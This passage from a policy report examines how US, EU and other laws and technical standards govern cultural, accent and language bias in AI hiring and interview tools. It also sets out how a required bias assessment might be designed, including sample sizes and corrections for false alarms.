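Title VII covers cultural traits mainly through its ban on national-origin discrimination. The EEOC's guidelines extend this ban to people rejected for having the "cultural or linguistic characteristics of a national origin group", which could include an accent or a way of answering questions. But the commission's July agenda also included withdrawing its interpretive guidance on national origin. National-origin discrimination would remain illegal, but an applicant penalized for her way of speaking would have less official support for arguing that this was discrimination.

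Courts allow employers to reject someone for an accent only if it materially interferes with the job. In *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989), Manuel Fragante, an immigrant from the Philippines, scored highest on the written test for a clerk's job at a motor-vehicle office. The city rejected him after an interview because of his accent. A federal appeals court upheld the decision, since the clerk would spend much of the day answering questions from the public.

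AI interviews complicate this test because a low score may show only that the software had trouble recognizing the applicant's speech. The city's interviewers, by contrast, thought that the public would struggle to understand Fragante. An employer defending a low AI score should have to show that customers or colleagues would also struggle to understand the applicant. California's employment regulations make accent discrimination unlawful unless the employer proves that the accent materially interferes with the person's ability to do the job.

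The EEOC's guidelines presume that requiring staff to speak English at all times is discriminatory, but they allow narrower rules that serve a business necessity. The appeals court that decided *Fragante* rejected this presumption in *Garcia v. Spun Steak* (1993), so the protection depends partly on where a case is heard. National origin is also a poor match for language. A tool could give lower scores to second-language speakers from 50 countries, but they don't form one national-origin group, and there may be too few people from each country to test separately.

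The law on caste is even less settled. Lawyers have argued that Title VII covers caste discrimination as a form of discrimination based on race, religion or national origin. Seattle banned it explicitly in 2023. California's legislature passed a similar bill that year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that state law already prohibited such discrimination. An employer can't infer from that dispute which caste groups to test, or how.

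Most applicants for jobs in Bangalore would have no claim in any case. Title VII doesn't protect non-citizens who work or apply for work outside the United States, even if the employer and the software vendor are both American.

### The ban on adjusting scores

US law also limits what an employer can do after finding a biased score. In the 1980s many state employment offices gave job seekers a federal aptitude test and reported each person's percentile within their own racial group, so two people with the same number of correct answers could get different results. The Civil Rights Act of 1991, which ended the practice, forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, use different cut-off scores or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

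Suppose an employer in New York finds that its interview tool scores applicants of Indian origin 0.4 points lower than equally able applicants of other origins. The employer could remove the bias by adding 0.4 to their scores or by lowering their pass mark from 2.8 to 2.4. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids both, with no exception for adjustments that make scores more accurate.

The employer can still change the tool for everyone. It could buy better transcription software, drop a question that works differently across cultures, or instruct the model to ignore grammar when grammar isn't part of the job. Applicants of Indian origin might gain most from these changes, but nobody's score would depend on their origin.

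It is less clear whether a developer may train a model to reduce gaps between groups, as pymetrics did. The finished model scores everyone by the same formula, which suggests that it doesn't adjust scores by group. But the developer chose the formula partly for its effect on racial results. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. An employer would be in a stronger position if it could show that the change corrected an error, such as inaccurate transcripts, and would have been worth making no matter which group benefited.

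In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it fairly for people of every race. Once people have taken the test, an employer needs strong evidence that keeping the results would break the law in order to throw them out for racial reasons. An employer that checks its interview tool before using it can therefore choose among fixes with less legal risk than one that discovers the problem after ranking applicants.

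### State duties

Several states are keeping or extending liability for discriminatory effects while the federal government retreats from it. Most require notices or records but leave testing to the employer.

| State | Status | Main duties | Bias testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Employment rules in force since October 2025; privacy rules on automated decisions apply from January 2027 | Avoid discriminatory tools and keep records for four years; from 2027, covered businesses must also give notice and access to information, with an opt-out in some cases | Not mandatory under the employment rules, but relevant evidence in a discrimination case |
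| Illinois | In force since January 2026 | Avoid AI with a discriminatory effect, don't use zip codes as proxies, and give notice that AI is in use | Not mandatory |
| New Jersey | Disparate-impact rules in force since December 2025 | Avoid practices with an unjustified disparate impact, including automated tools | Not mandatory |
| Connecticut | Applies from October 2027 | Tell applicants and employees about the tool, its purpose and the data it uses | Not mandatory, but courts may consider it |

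California's employment rules come closest to addressing bias in AI interviews. They warn that systems analysing tone of voice, facial expressions or behaviour may discriminate by national origin and other characteristics.

Illinois employers already have to give notice but don't know exactly what it must contain. Cunningham and Witt report that, as of June 2026, the state had drafted detailed rules but postponed them. An older Illinois law covers AI analysis of video interviews. An employer that relies only on this analysis to choose people for in-person interviews must report to the state each year the race and ethnicity of those it selects and rejects. These reports give the state data on actual decisions, but an employer can avoid reporting by having a person take part in the choice.

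Cunningham and Witt note that earlier versions of Connecticut's bill would have made employers give the main reasons for an adverse decision. The final law doesn't, so a rejected applicant will know which tool the employer used but may not learn that it transcribed her speech incorrectly. However, employers can't defend themselves by blaming the tool, and evidence that they tested it for bias can count in their favour. Employers therefore have a reason to test for accent and language effects even though the law doesn't require it.

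### The Workday litigation

A lawsuit against Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, may show whether vendors share this liability. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023, saying he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and been rejected every time. In April 2024, under the previous administration, the EEOC filed a brief supporting his argument that the law could apply to Workday.

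In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims against Workday but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue. The judge reasoned that Workday could be the employers' agent if they had delegated applicant screening to its software. In May 2025 the judge let the age-discrimination claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software is biased. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says that its customers make the hiring decisions.

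If courts hold vendors liable, the companies with the most data will have a stronger reason to test for bias. Mobley's case doesn't address how the law treats accent or language, though. The Justice Department opinion would narrow the racial claim if courts adopted its reasoning, but it expressly doesn't address age discrimination, so it doesn't directly help Workday against the collective action.

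## The European Union, other countries and technical standards

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to look for bias before they sell certain AI systems, whereas US law mostly leaves applicants to prove discrimination after a tool has rejected them. Most of this duty falls on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed. The deployer, which uses the system, has fewer duties. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include those for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits.

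Suppose the employer recruiting in London and Bangalore, which are both outside the EU, has its head office in Dublin. The Act covers any deployer established in the EU, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also covers companies elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU. The employer therefore couldn't avoid the Act by having an Indian subsidiary run the interviews and send the scores to Dublin.

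### What Article 10 requires of providers

Article 10 governs the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. The current text, published in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires providers to examine these data for biases that are likely to harm people's health or safety, have a "negative impact on fundamental rights" or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Providers must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

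The article doesn't mention culture or language, but two of its paragraphs could cover them. Under paragraph 3, the data must have appropriate statistical properties for the "persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Under paragraph 4, the data must take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the system's purpose requires. The way people talk about themselves in an interview is surely part of a behavioural setting.

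The reference to fundamental rights also matters because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights covers more grounds of discrimination than EU employment directives do. The directives prohibit discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin but don't list first language or accent. The Charter also prohibits discrimination based on language and membership of a national minority. A provider that found its transcription software less accurate for Romanian speakers of English would therefore struggle to argue that Article 10 let it ignore the result. Recital 67, an explanatory passage in the Act, gives "racial or ethnic groups" as its only example of vulnerable groups in the part quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

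Providers partly control how much of this applies to them, because they define the system's intended purpose in their instructions and sales materials. If a vendor says its tool is for English-language interviews in Ireland, it has little reason to collect recordings from Bangalore. It should still include recordings of people who grew up in India and now apply for jobs in Dublin, because employers will use the tool on applicants like them.

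Representative data may not be enough to test for bias against such a group. Suppose 3% of Dublin applicants grew up speaking an Indian language. A representative test set of 1,000 interviews would contain 30 of them. If the tool passed 15, the provider could conclude only that the group's true pass rate was probably between 32% and 68%. The provider could detect only a very large gap unless it tested many more of these speakers than a representative set would contain. The phrase "appropriate statistical properties" might require this, but Article 10 gives no minimum number.

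Article 42 makes the duty in Article 10(4) easier to satisfy, because a system is presumed to comply if its provider trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting where it will be used. Article 42 doesn't specify how closely the data must reflect that setting, or which differences between speakers matter.

Article 10 also focuses on data, but the problem in the Dublin employer's tool may have another source. The vendor might have written a prompt for an existing language model instead of training its own. For systems developed without training a model, Article 10 applies only to the testing data. It's unclear whether such a vendor could use that exception, because somebody trained the underlying model. Even if it could, it would have to examine its test data for bias. But the article doesn't expressly require any provider to compare selection rates or scores between groups, or to publish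 what it finds.

### Which deployers must assess fundamental rights

The closest thing in the Act to a cross-cultural assessment is the fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires it of public bodies and of private organisations that provide public services, for nearly all the high-risk uses the Act lists. These services include education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice, according to the Commission's *Recital 96*. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #6* explains that any deployer must also complete an assessment before using AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, are exempt.

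Most private employers therefore fall outside Article 27 when they use AI to hire people. The table applies the wording to some typical cases.

| Deployer and use | Assessment required? |
|---|---|
| A city council screens applicants for office jobs | Yes, as a public body |
| A private hospital scores interviews with nurses | Apparently yes, because it provides a public service |
| A bank decides who gets a loan | Yes, because of the use |
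| The same bank screens applicants for jobs | Generally no |
| A software company scores interviews with engineers | No |

It is least certain whether the duty applies to the hospital. Read literally, the duty depends on who the deployer is, so it would cover the hospital's hiring as well as its patient care. The hospital might argue that the duty should cover only systems used to provide healthcare. Either way, the same interview tool could require an assessment in one workplace and not in another, although a biased score would harm applicants equally in both.

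A deployer covered by Article 27 must describe how, when and how often it will use the system, the groups likely to be affected "in the specific context", the risks of harm to them, and the arrangements for human oversight. It must also explain what it will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the authority that supervises AI products, using a questionnaire that the Commission's AI Office must develop. The deployer must update the information if it considers that circumstances have changed.

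The deployer could usefully record here that applicants include second-language speakers and that the software might not recognise their speech correctly. But the deployer could describe this risk without measuring it, and in similar cases may rely on an earlier assessment or one by the provider. A voluntary guide from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights goes further. It advises organisations to involve potentially affected people, monitor the measures they take and tell the public about them, according to the summary in ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

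Private employers outside Article 27 may still need a data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the AI Act connects the two kinds of assessment, so an employer can use information from the provider in its own assessment. The employer could include accent and language effects in that assessment, though the GDPR doesn't prescribe a test for them. The AI Act also allows national laws and collective agreements that give workers more protection.

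### The delay to December 2027

None of these high-risk duties applies to recruitment yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

That is a reasonable argument for giving vendors more time to prepare detailed documentation, but a weaker one for postponing every duty, since a vendor can check whether its transcription software makes more errors with some accents than others without a European standard.

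The delay could last longer than 16 months for some tools. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems on the market before 2 December 2027 must meet the requirements only if they are substantially modified after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they are modified.

Authorities will therefore need to decide when an updated interview tool counts as substantially modified. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This assessment checks that a system meets the legal requirements, and an older tool may never have had one. The decision matters because replacing the language model can change scores considerably, as in the essay-scoring experiment described earlier, even if the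 vendor keeps the same questions and prompt.

### Using sensitive data to detect bias

The July amendments also made it easier to obtain evidence of bias. To calculate selection rates by ethnicity, an employer has to know applicants' ethnicity, which many European employers don't record. The GDPR treats racial or ethnic origin, like religion and health, as a special category of data and generally forbids organisations to process it without a specific legal basis. An employer could therefore comply with privacy law by not collecting the information, but then have no way of knowing whether its tool rejected one ethnic group more often. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024), which covers the original rules, identifies this as a clash between non-discrimination and data protection law.

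The 2024 Act let only providers of high-risk systems use these data to detect and correct bias. The new rule, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer can now use these data to check its own hiring tool for bias. The rule took effect with the 2026 amendments so that providers could prepare before the high-risk duties begin.

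Organisations may use the data only "exceptionally" and where "strictly necessary". They must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- limit re-use of the data and protect people's identities, for example through pseudonyms;
- restrict and document access;
- keep the data from other parties;
- delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
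- record why they needed the data.

The first condition affects the choice of test. An employer can swap the names on a set of transcripts without knowing anyone's ethnicity. But this test can't detect a penalty for the way people speak, so the employer would have good reason to check real selection rates as well.

The ban on sharing is harder to reconcile with good testing, which works best when vendors combine data from many clients. If employers can't send them applicants' ethnicity, vendors will have to collect it themselves or receive only totals that don't identify anyone. The deletion rule could also cause trouble. If a vendor corrects one bias but introduces another in its next update, the employer would need new data to find it. These safeguards still have a purpose, since a database of applicants' ethnicity could be used to discriminate.

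The EU's data protection authorities wanted tighter limits. National Law Review dates their joint opinion on the proposal to 20 January 2026. They recommended allowing this use of sensitive data only where the risk from bias was "sufficiently serious", according to Mondaq, a legal news site. The final text has a similar limit but doesn't use that phrase. Organisations that gained the permission in 2026 may use the data only if the suspected bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to prohibited discrimination.

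Article 4a permits checks for bias but doesn't require deployers, or the providers of systems that aren't high-risk, to make them. Applicants can also decline to disclose their race, which was missing for most applicants in the pymetrics records even though the company asked for it. Even with data on ethnicity, developers can't always build a non-discriminatory system, as IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* points out.

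First language, accent and nationality are not special categories of data under the GDPR, so employers can record them under its ordinary rules. Employers would still need to be careful, because a first language such as Kannada or Romani can reveal a person's ethnic origin. The GDPR doesn't list caste as a special category either, and it's uncertain whether caste counts as ethnic origin or religion.

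### How standards give a presumption of conformity

The AI Act sets out what systems must achieve and leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European Commission asks Europe's standards bodies to write. For AI, a joint committee of two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, prepares each draft. National standards bodies then comment on it and vote. If the Commission accepts the finished standard, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal.

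A provider that follows the standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. To challenge the system, they need evidence that it doesn't comply. Using the standard is voluntary, as *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) notes, but a provider that uses another method has to justify it. The presumption is especially valuable in recruitment because providers of hiring tools assess their own compliance, without an outside body to certify it.

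Suppose a standard required providers to compare error rates by sex and age group, but not by accent. A vendor could follow it, benefit from the presumption of conformity and never discover that its software often gets Romanian applicants' words wrong. An authority that suspected the problem could argue that the standard didn't cover this part of Article 10, but its position would be much stronger if the standard had named accents.

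The Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies miss their deadline or produce standards that "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". It can do so only if no reference to a suitable standard has appeared in the Official Journal and none is likely within a reasonable period.

### The draft standard on managing bias

The most relevant standard is the draft prEN 18283, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, it covers bias testing, fairness measures and ways to reduce bias for Article 10. A related draft on data quality, prEN 18284, relies on it.

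Work on prEN 18283 began in November 2024. ETUC reported that the drafters reviewed it at a three-day workshop in Delft in January 2026 and aimed to send it to the Commission by 15 June, before opening it to public comment. The German standards body DIN's project page, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), lists a draft dated November 2026 but doesn't show whether the comment period has opened. The standard is not finished and gives nobody a presumption of conformity.

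The published scope covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from design choices such as the algorithm. It doesn't mention language, culture or any particular group, though the full standard may be more specific. In its original request, quoted in *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025), the Commission asked for procedures to address bias and "potential for proxy discrimination", which could include discrimination through accent or writing style.

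In the scope, DIN describes the subject as bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This wording is a problem for cross-cultural testing. If an interview tool is specified to reward confident self-promotion, lower scores for modest applicants might be what the provider wanted. The scope also refers to the context of the AI Act, so a provider presumably can't make unlawful discrimination acceptable by specifying it. But many penalties for communication style are not clearly unlawful, and whether anyone examines them may depend on the provider's specification.

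A separate technical report in the same programme covers language more fully. According to ETUC's description, prEN ISO/IEC TR 23281 gives an overview of language-processing tasks, considers how language diversity affects them and includes "all languages, dialects and variants, whether official or not". This could help testers decide which kinds of speech to include. But the report describes tasks, and following it would not show that an interview tool treats speakers fairly.

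The timetable could also limit critics' influence. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up several AI standards. If a draft receives enough support at the comment stage, they will skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next edition (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If prEN 18283 takes this route, a request to add tests for accents could have no effect on the first edition, even if it is convincing and arrives in time.

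The draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, failed its first vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. It has since been published and is listed by Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, so a failed vote need not delay a standard for years.

### Who should decide what counts as bias

Davis and Schmidt argue that the AI Act hands difficult moral and political questions to standards bodies, whose expertise is mainly technical. People disagree about what bias is and how much is acceptable. Standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to answer these questions themselves, but if they wait for all the interested parties to agree, they may never finish. They could also write a standard that is too vague to help or too detailed to suit most of the systems it covers.

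Experience suggests that vagueness is the more likely result. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) notes that European standards bodies typically avoid hard questions about what ought to happen. The EESC, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, goes further in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* by insisting that standards remain technical tools and not regulate workers' rights or working conditions. But a standard on bias in hiring tools can hardly avoid affecting workers' rights, even if it only describes how to run a test.

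The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory has objected to the process itself. Its complaint led the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, to open an inquiry in September 2025. The Ombudsman describes the inquiry in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In a letter of May 2026, the Ombudsman thanked the Commission for a detailed response and for providing documents. The inquiry was still open then.

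Davis and Schmidt also make the case for standards. Technology changes faster than legislation, so lawmakers can set general goals and let specialists revise the methods. Companies can be more certain about what will satisfy the law, and can use similar methods in several countries. The Commission has responded to some of the criticism by telling CEN and CENELEC to "gather relevant expertise" in fundamental rights and data protection. CEN-CENELEC says the comment stage remains open to all stakeholders. ETUC, a confederation of trade unions, provides the secretariat for a newsletter that aims to widen participation.

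These measures should improve the drafts, but commenting on a draft is not the same as voting on it. Rejected applicants are also unlikely to read a technical standard or attend a three-day workshop on it. Dividing the work between standards bodies and legislators or regulators would address much of the criticism. Standards bodies are well placed to explain how to measure word error rates for different accents, how many speakers to record and how to report uncertainty. Legislators or regulators, who answer to the public, should decide which groups providers must consider and how large a gap is unacceptable.

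### International standards on bias

Providers that don't want to wait for the European standard can use several international documents. All are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and none gives a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

ISO/IEC 42005, the impact assessment guidance described earlier, has a heading for languages but none for culture. An organisation that follows it would probably record that its tool will be used to interview English speakers in Ireland and India, but could do so without checking how accurately the tool interprets their answers.

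The technical report TR 24027 concentrates on finding bias. Its scope, published in BSI's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making*, covers methods for measuring bias at every stage of a system's life. The report treats any systematic difference in how people or groups are treated as bias, whether or not the law protects those groups. The table of contents of ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) lists societal bias, in-group bias and "out-group homogeneity bias", the tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of one's own. A developer in Dublin who treats all Indian applicants as one group would show this last bias. The report can help an assessor notice such errors, but it contains no binding requirements.

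The technical specification TS 12791 is about reducing bias. *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023) describes a draft that covers techniques for treating unwanted bias in classification, which sorts cases into categories, and regression, which predicts numbers. The published European version, CEN-CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), includes headings on identifying stakeholders, choosing data sources and setting acceptance criteria. Scoring an interview from 1 to 5 resembles regression, but a chatbot does it by generating text. An employer that only writes the prompt can't use some of the techniques, because it can't retrain the model or rebalance its training data. Davis and Schmidt add that the European documents available when they wrote, including this one, avoid the question of what bias is.

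IEEE 7003, published by the engineering association IEEE in January 2025, provides the clearest basis for considering groups the law doesn't protect. It sets out a process for identifying affected people, choosing suitable data, and documenting and monitoring bias. IEEE's project description for the standard referred to bias against groups not explicitly protected by law, where there are good reasons to consider that bias inappropriate. Second-language speakers would easily fit this description, but the organisation using the standard still has to decide whether its reasons are good enough.

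### The Council of Europe, Canada, South Korea and India

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a method called HUDERIA in November 2024 for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors examine the system's context, consult the people it may affect, rate each risk and plan how to reduce it. They rate a risk by how likely, serious and reversible the harm is and how many people it would affect. They should also reflect on how their own backgrounds might limit what they notice, which could help a team in Dublin question its ideas about what makes a good interview. HUDERIA is voluntary guidance. Countries that join the Council's AI convention must adopt a method for assessing risks, but they can choose a different one.

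Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is mandatory only for federal departments that use automated systems in administrative decisions. Officials answer questions about the system's risks and safeguards, and the resulting score places it at one of four impact levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, its risk score falls by 15%, which would move a score of 55% from the third level to the second. Departments must test data and models for unintended bias before launch. For all but the lowest-impact systems, they must also consider how effects differ by gender and other identity factors, such as ethnicity and religion. They must publish the completed assessment. Departments can consider language and culture within this framework, but answering the questionnaire doesn't itself show how a system treats different speakers,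 and private employers don't have to complete it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to private companies. It classifies AI used in hiring and loan decisions as "high-impact" if it significantly affects people's rights. Companies that offer products or services using such AI must make efforts to assess its effect on fundamental rights beforehand. This is weaker than a duty to complete an assessment, although government agencies are supposed to favour products that have had one. The provision doesn't specifically require tests by culture or language. A company could reasonably include migrants who speak Korean as a second language in its assessment, but it could also test only for differences by sex and age.

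India relies mainly on voluntary guidance. Its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 include fairness and equity among seven principles and call for attention to marginalised communities, but don't create a legal duty to assess hiring tools. The Bureau of Indian Standards has also proposed adopting TR 24027 without changes. Its draft, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2025), was open for comment until 30 November 2025. Adopting an identical text would make it easier for Indian companies to work with foreign clients, but would add nothing about caste, regional languages or the unreliable data that Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees described. Protection for the employer's applicants in Bangalore would still depend mainly on what the employer chose to test.

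None of these instruments singles out a cultural group, as New Zealand's biometric code does with Māori. Several would allow an assessor to examine language and culture, but they largely let the organisation carrying out the assessment choose which groups to consider.

| Instrument | What it requires or offers | Of whom | From when | Does it reach culture or language? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Examine data for bias and use data suited to the groups and setting | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for recruitment and other listed uses | Names neither, but "setting" and fundamental rights could cover both |
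| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Describe affected groups, risks and responses | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers in credit scoring and life and health insurance | 2 December 2027 | If the deployer identifies such groups |
| EU AI Act, Article 4a | Permission to use sensitive data to detect bias, under six conditions | Providers and deployers | July 2026 | Covers ethnicity and religion; language data usually need no special permission |
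| prEN 18283 | Methods and requirements for managing bias | Providers that choose to follow it | Still a draft | Published scope names neither |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance on impact assessments | Voluntary | 2025 | Has a heading for languages, none for culture |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Methods for measuring bias | Voluntary | 2021 | Broad definition of bias could cover both |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Techniques for reducing bias | Voluntary | 2024 | If the user identifies such groups |
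| IEEE 7003 | A process for identifying and documenting bias | Voluntary | January 2025 | Can cover groups the law does not protect |
| HUDERIA | Risk assessment and consultation | Voluntary | November 2024 | Through consultation and attention to context |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | A scored, published questionnaire | Federal departments | 2020 | Through analysis of identity factors |
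| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Efforts to assess effects on fundamental rights | Companies offering high-impact AI | 22 January 2026 | No specific test |
| India's AI Governance Guidelines | Principles including fairness and equity | Voluntary | November 2025 | Through attention to marginalised communities |

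## What a legal requirement would have to specify

A law requiring cross-cultural assessments would have to specify which systems need an assessment, which groups and tests to include, what results require action, who conducts it, what the public can read and who enforces the rule. Existing laws and standards mostly leave these questions to companies.

As a test case, suppose the employer recruiting in London and Bangalore buys its video-interview tool from a vendor that has so far sold it only in the UK. The five questions, the scoring and the pass mark of 2.8 are the same as before.

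### Systems and changes that need an assessment

A rule can define the systems it covers by their technology, by how much weight employers give their output, or by the decision they help to make. New York City's law uses the second test, which largely lets employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. *Auditing Work* (2024), a study based on interviews with 16 people involved in the city's bias audits, found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition so much that most companies considered their tools exempt.

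The type of decision is a better test, because an employer can't change it by rewording its instructions to recruiters. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that both screens job applicants and drafts emails, where only the screening may need an independent evaluation. A rule could cover any software whose score, ranking or summary reaches someone deciding whether an applicant progresses. This would include some minor tools, so a legislature might exempt employers that screen only a few hundred people a year but still require their vendors to test the software.

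The rule must also specify when an assessment expires. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding about one version of a system should not carry over to a new version, country or group of users. Applied strictly, this would require a full assessment after every update, and vendors might delay useful repairs to avoid it. A less demanding rule would require a full assessment for a new country, interview language or set of questions. After a software update, the vendor would only rescore a fixed set of recordings that already have human-checked transcripts. It would repeat the full assessment if more pass-or-fail results changed between the old and new versions than between two runs of the old version.

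The move into India would therefore require a full assessment before the employer used the tool in Bangalore. The vendor would also need paid volunteers, or applicants who agreed, to provide recordings it could keep for later checks.

### Groups

A law could list the groups an assessment must cover, let the assessor choose them, or require a short list and make the assessor explain any additions. A fixed list lets a regulator compare tools, but the social divisions that matter in Bangalore differ from those in London. Letting the assessor choose fits local conditions better, but a vendor could pick broad groups that hide disparities within them.

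The mixed approach seems best. The law could require results broken down by country and first language, and by any other group that affected people have given good reasons to think is at risk. This would allow an assessment to include caste without putting it on every form in every country. Applicants should describe their own background and be free to decline.

In the test case, the vendor might compare native and non-native English speakers in London with Kannada, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu speakers in Bangalore, which makes six groups. Separating men from women as well would make twelve.

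### Sample sizes and false alarms

The number of groups largely determines the cost. To compare two selection rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, an assessor needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the true rates are equal. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five. For rates of 50% and 40%, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people per group. Twelve groups need about 4,600 people.

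Samples are often much smaller. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the impact ratio with a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. With groups of that size, a statistical test would detect a true gap of 10 percentage points only about 30% of the time.

A small sample can even show the wrong group as worse off. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending, with a true gap of 7 percentage points between Black and White people. Over 10% of the estimates from samples of 1,000 people, and 25% from samples of 500, reversed the gap. Random sampling alone should reverse it only about 5% of the time with 500 people. The simulations also retrained the model and resampled each sample, which probably explains the higher figures.

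Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If an assessor makes twelve independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Comparing every pair among twelve groups would take 66 tests and produce about three false alarms on average. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, but each test then needs more people to detect a difference of the same size.

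| Selection rates to tell apart | People per group, one comparison | Twelve groups | People per group, corrected for twelve comparisons | Twelve groups, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 90 | 1,100 | 160 | 1,900 |
| 50% and 40% | 385 | 4,600 | 670 | 8,100 |
| 50% and 45% | 1,560 | 18,700 | 2,730 | 32,800 |

A correction can change the findings considerably. When Bommasani and colleagues applied a less severe one to the pymetrics records, the number of positions with an adverse impact on Hispanic applicants fell from 46 to six, though some of the other 40 may have had a real adverse impact.

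A rule could instead require two stages. The assessor would test all the groups at the 5% level, then retest any significant gap on new applicants and count it only if the retest also found a significant gap in the same direction. The chance of any false alarm among twelve groups would fall to about 1.5%. The chance of confirming a real 10-point gap would also fall, from 80% to 64%, so a regulator should require larger samples where an error would do serious harm.

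Few employers could test twelve groups. The vendor could do so with mock interviews, while the employer compared only its two cities.

### Compulsory tests

If a rule doesn't specify the method, companies can choose one that makes their systems look good. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, although different test data can lead to very different results. Gerchick and colleagues describe a risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor reports whichever data or model gives the best figures. Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring evaluators to record their questions, methods and the system version before testing begins, and to justify any later change.

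A single required ratio is easy to calculate and compare, but it can't identify the cause of a gap. A long list of required tests would include some that don't apply to a particular tool. For interview software, a reasonable minimum would be selection rates, a comparison of human and automatic transcripts, and a check for questions that work differently across groups. Evidence that scores mean the same thing in each group would be required only where the sample could support it.

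Suppose the employer runs a trial with 400 applicants in each city and doesn't show recruiters the scores. The assessor has people transcribe all 800 interviews, then scores those transcripts with the same model. The assessor finds that Bangalore applicants do worse on "Tell me about a time you disagreed with your manager" than London applicants who did equally well on the other four questions.

| Version of the tool | London applicants who pass | Bangalore applicants who pass | Gap (percentage points) |
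|---|---|---|---|
| As sold | 200 of 400 (50%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 10 |
| With human transcripts | 202 (50.5%) | 180 (45%) | 5.5 |
| With human transcripts and without the question about disagreement | 204 (51%) | 190 (47.5%) | 3.5 |

The original gap has a *z* of 2.8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the impact ratio is exactly 0.80, so the four-fifths rule alone would not trigger scrutiny. Nearly half the gap disappears when people do the transcribing.

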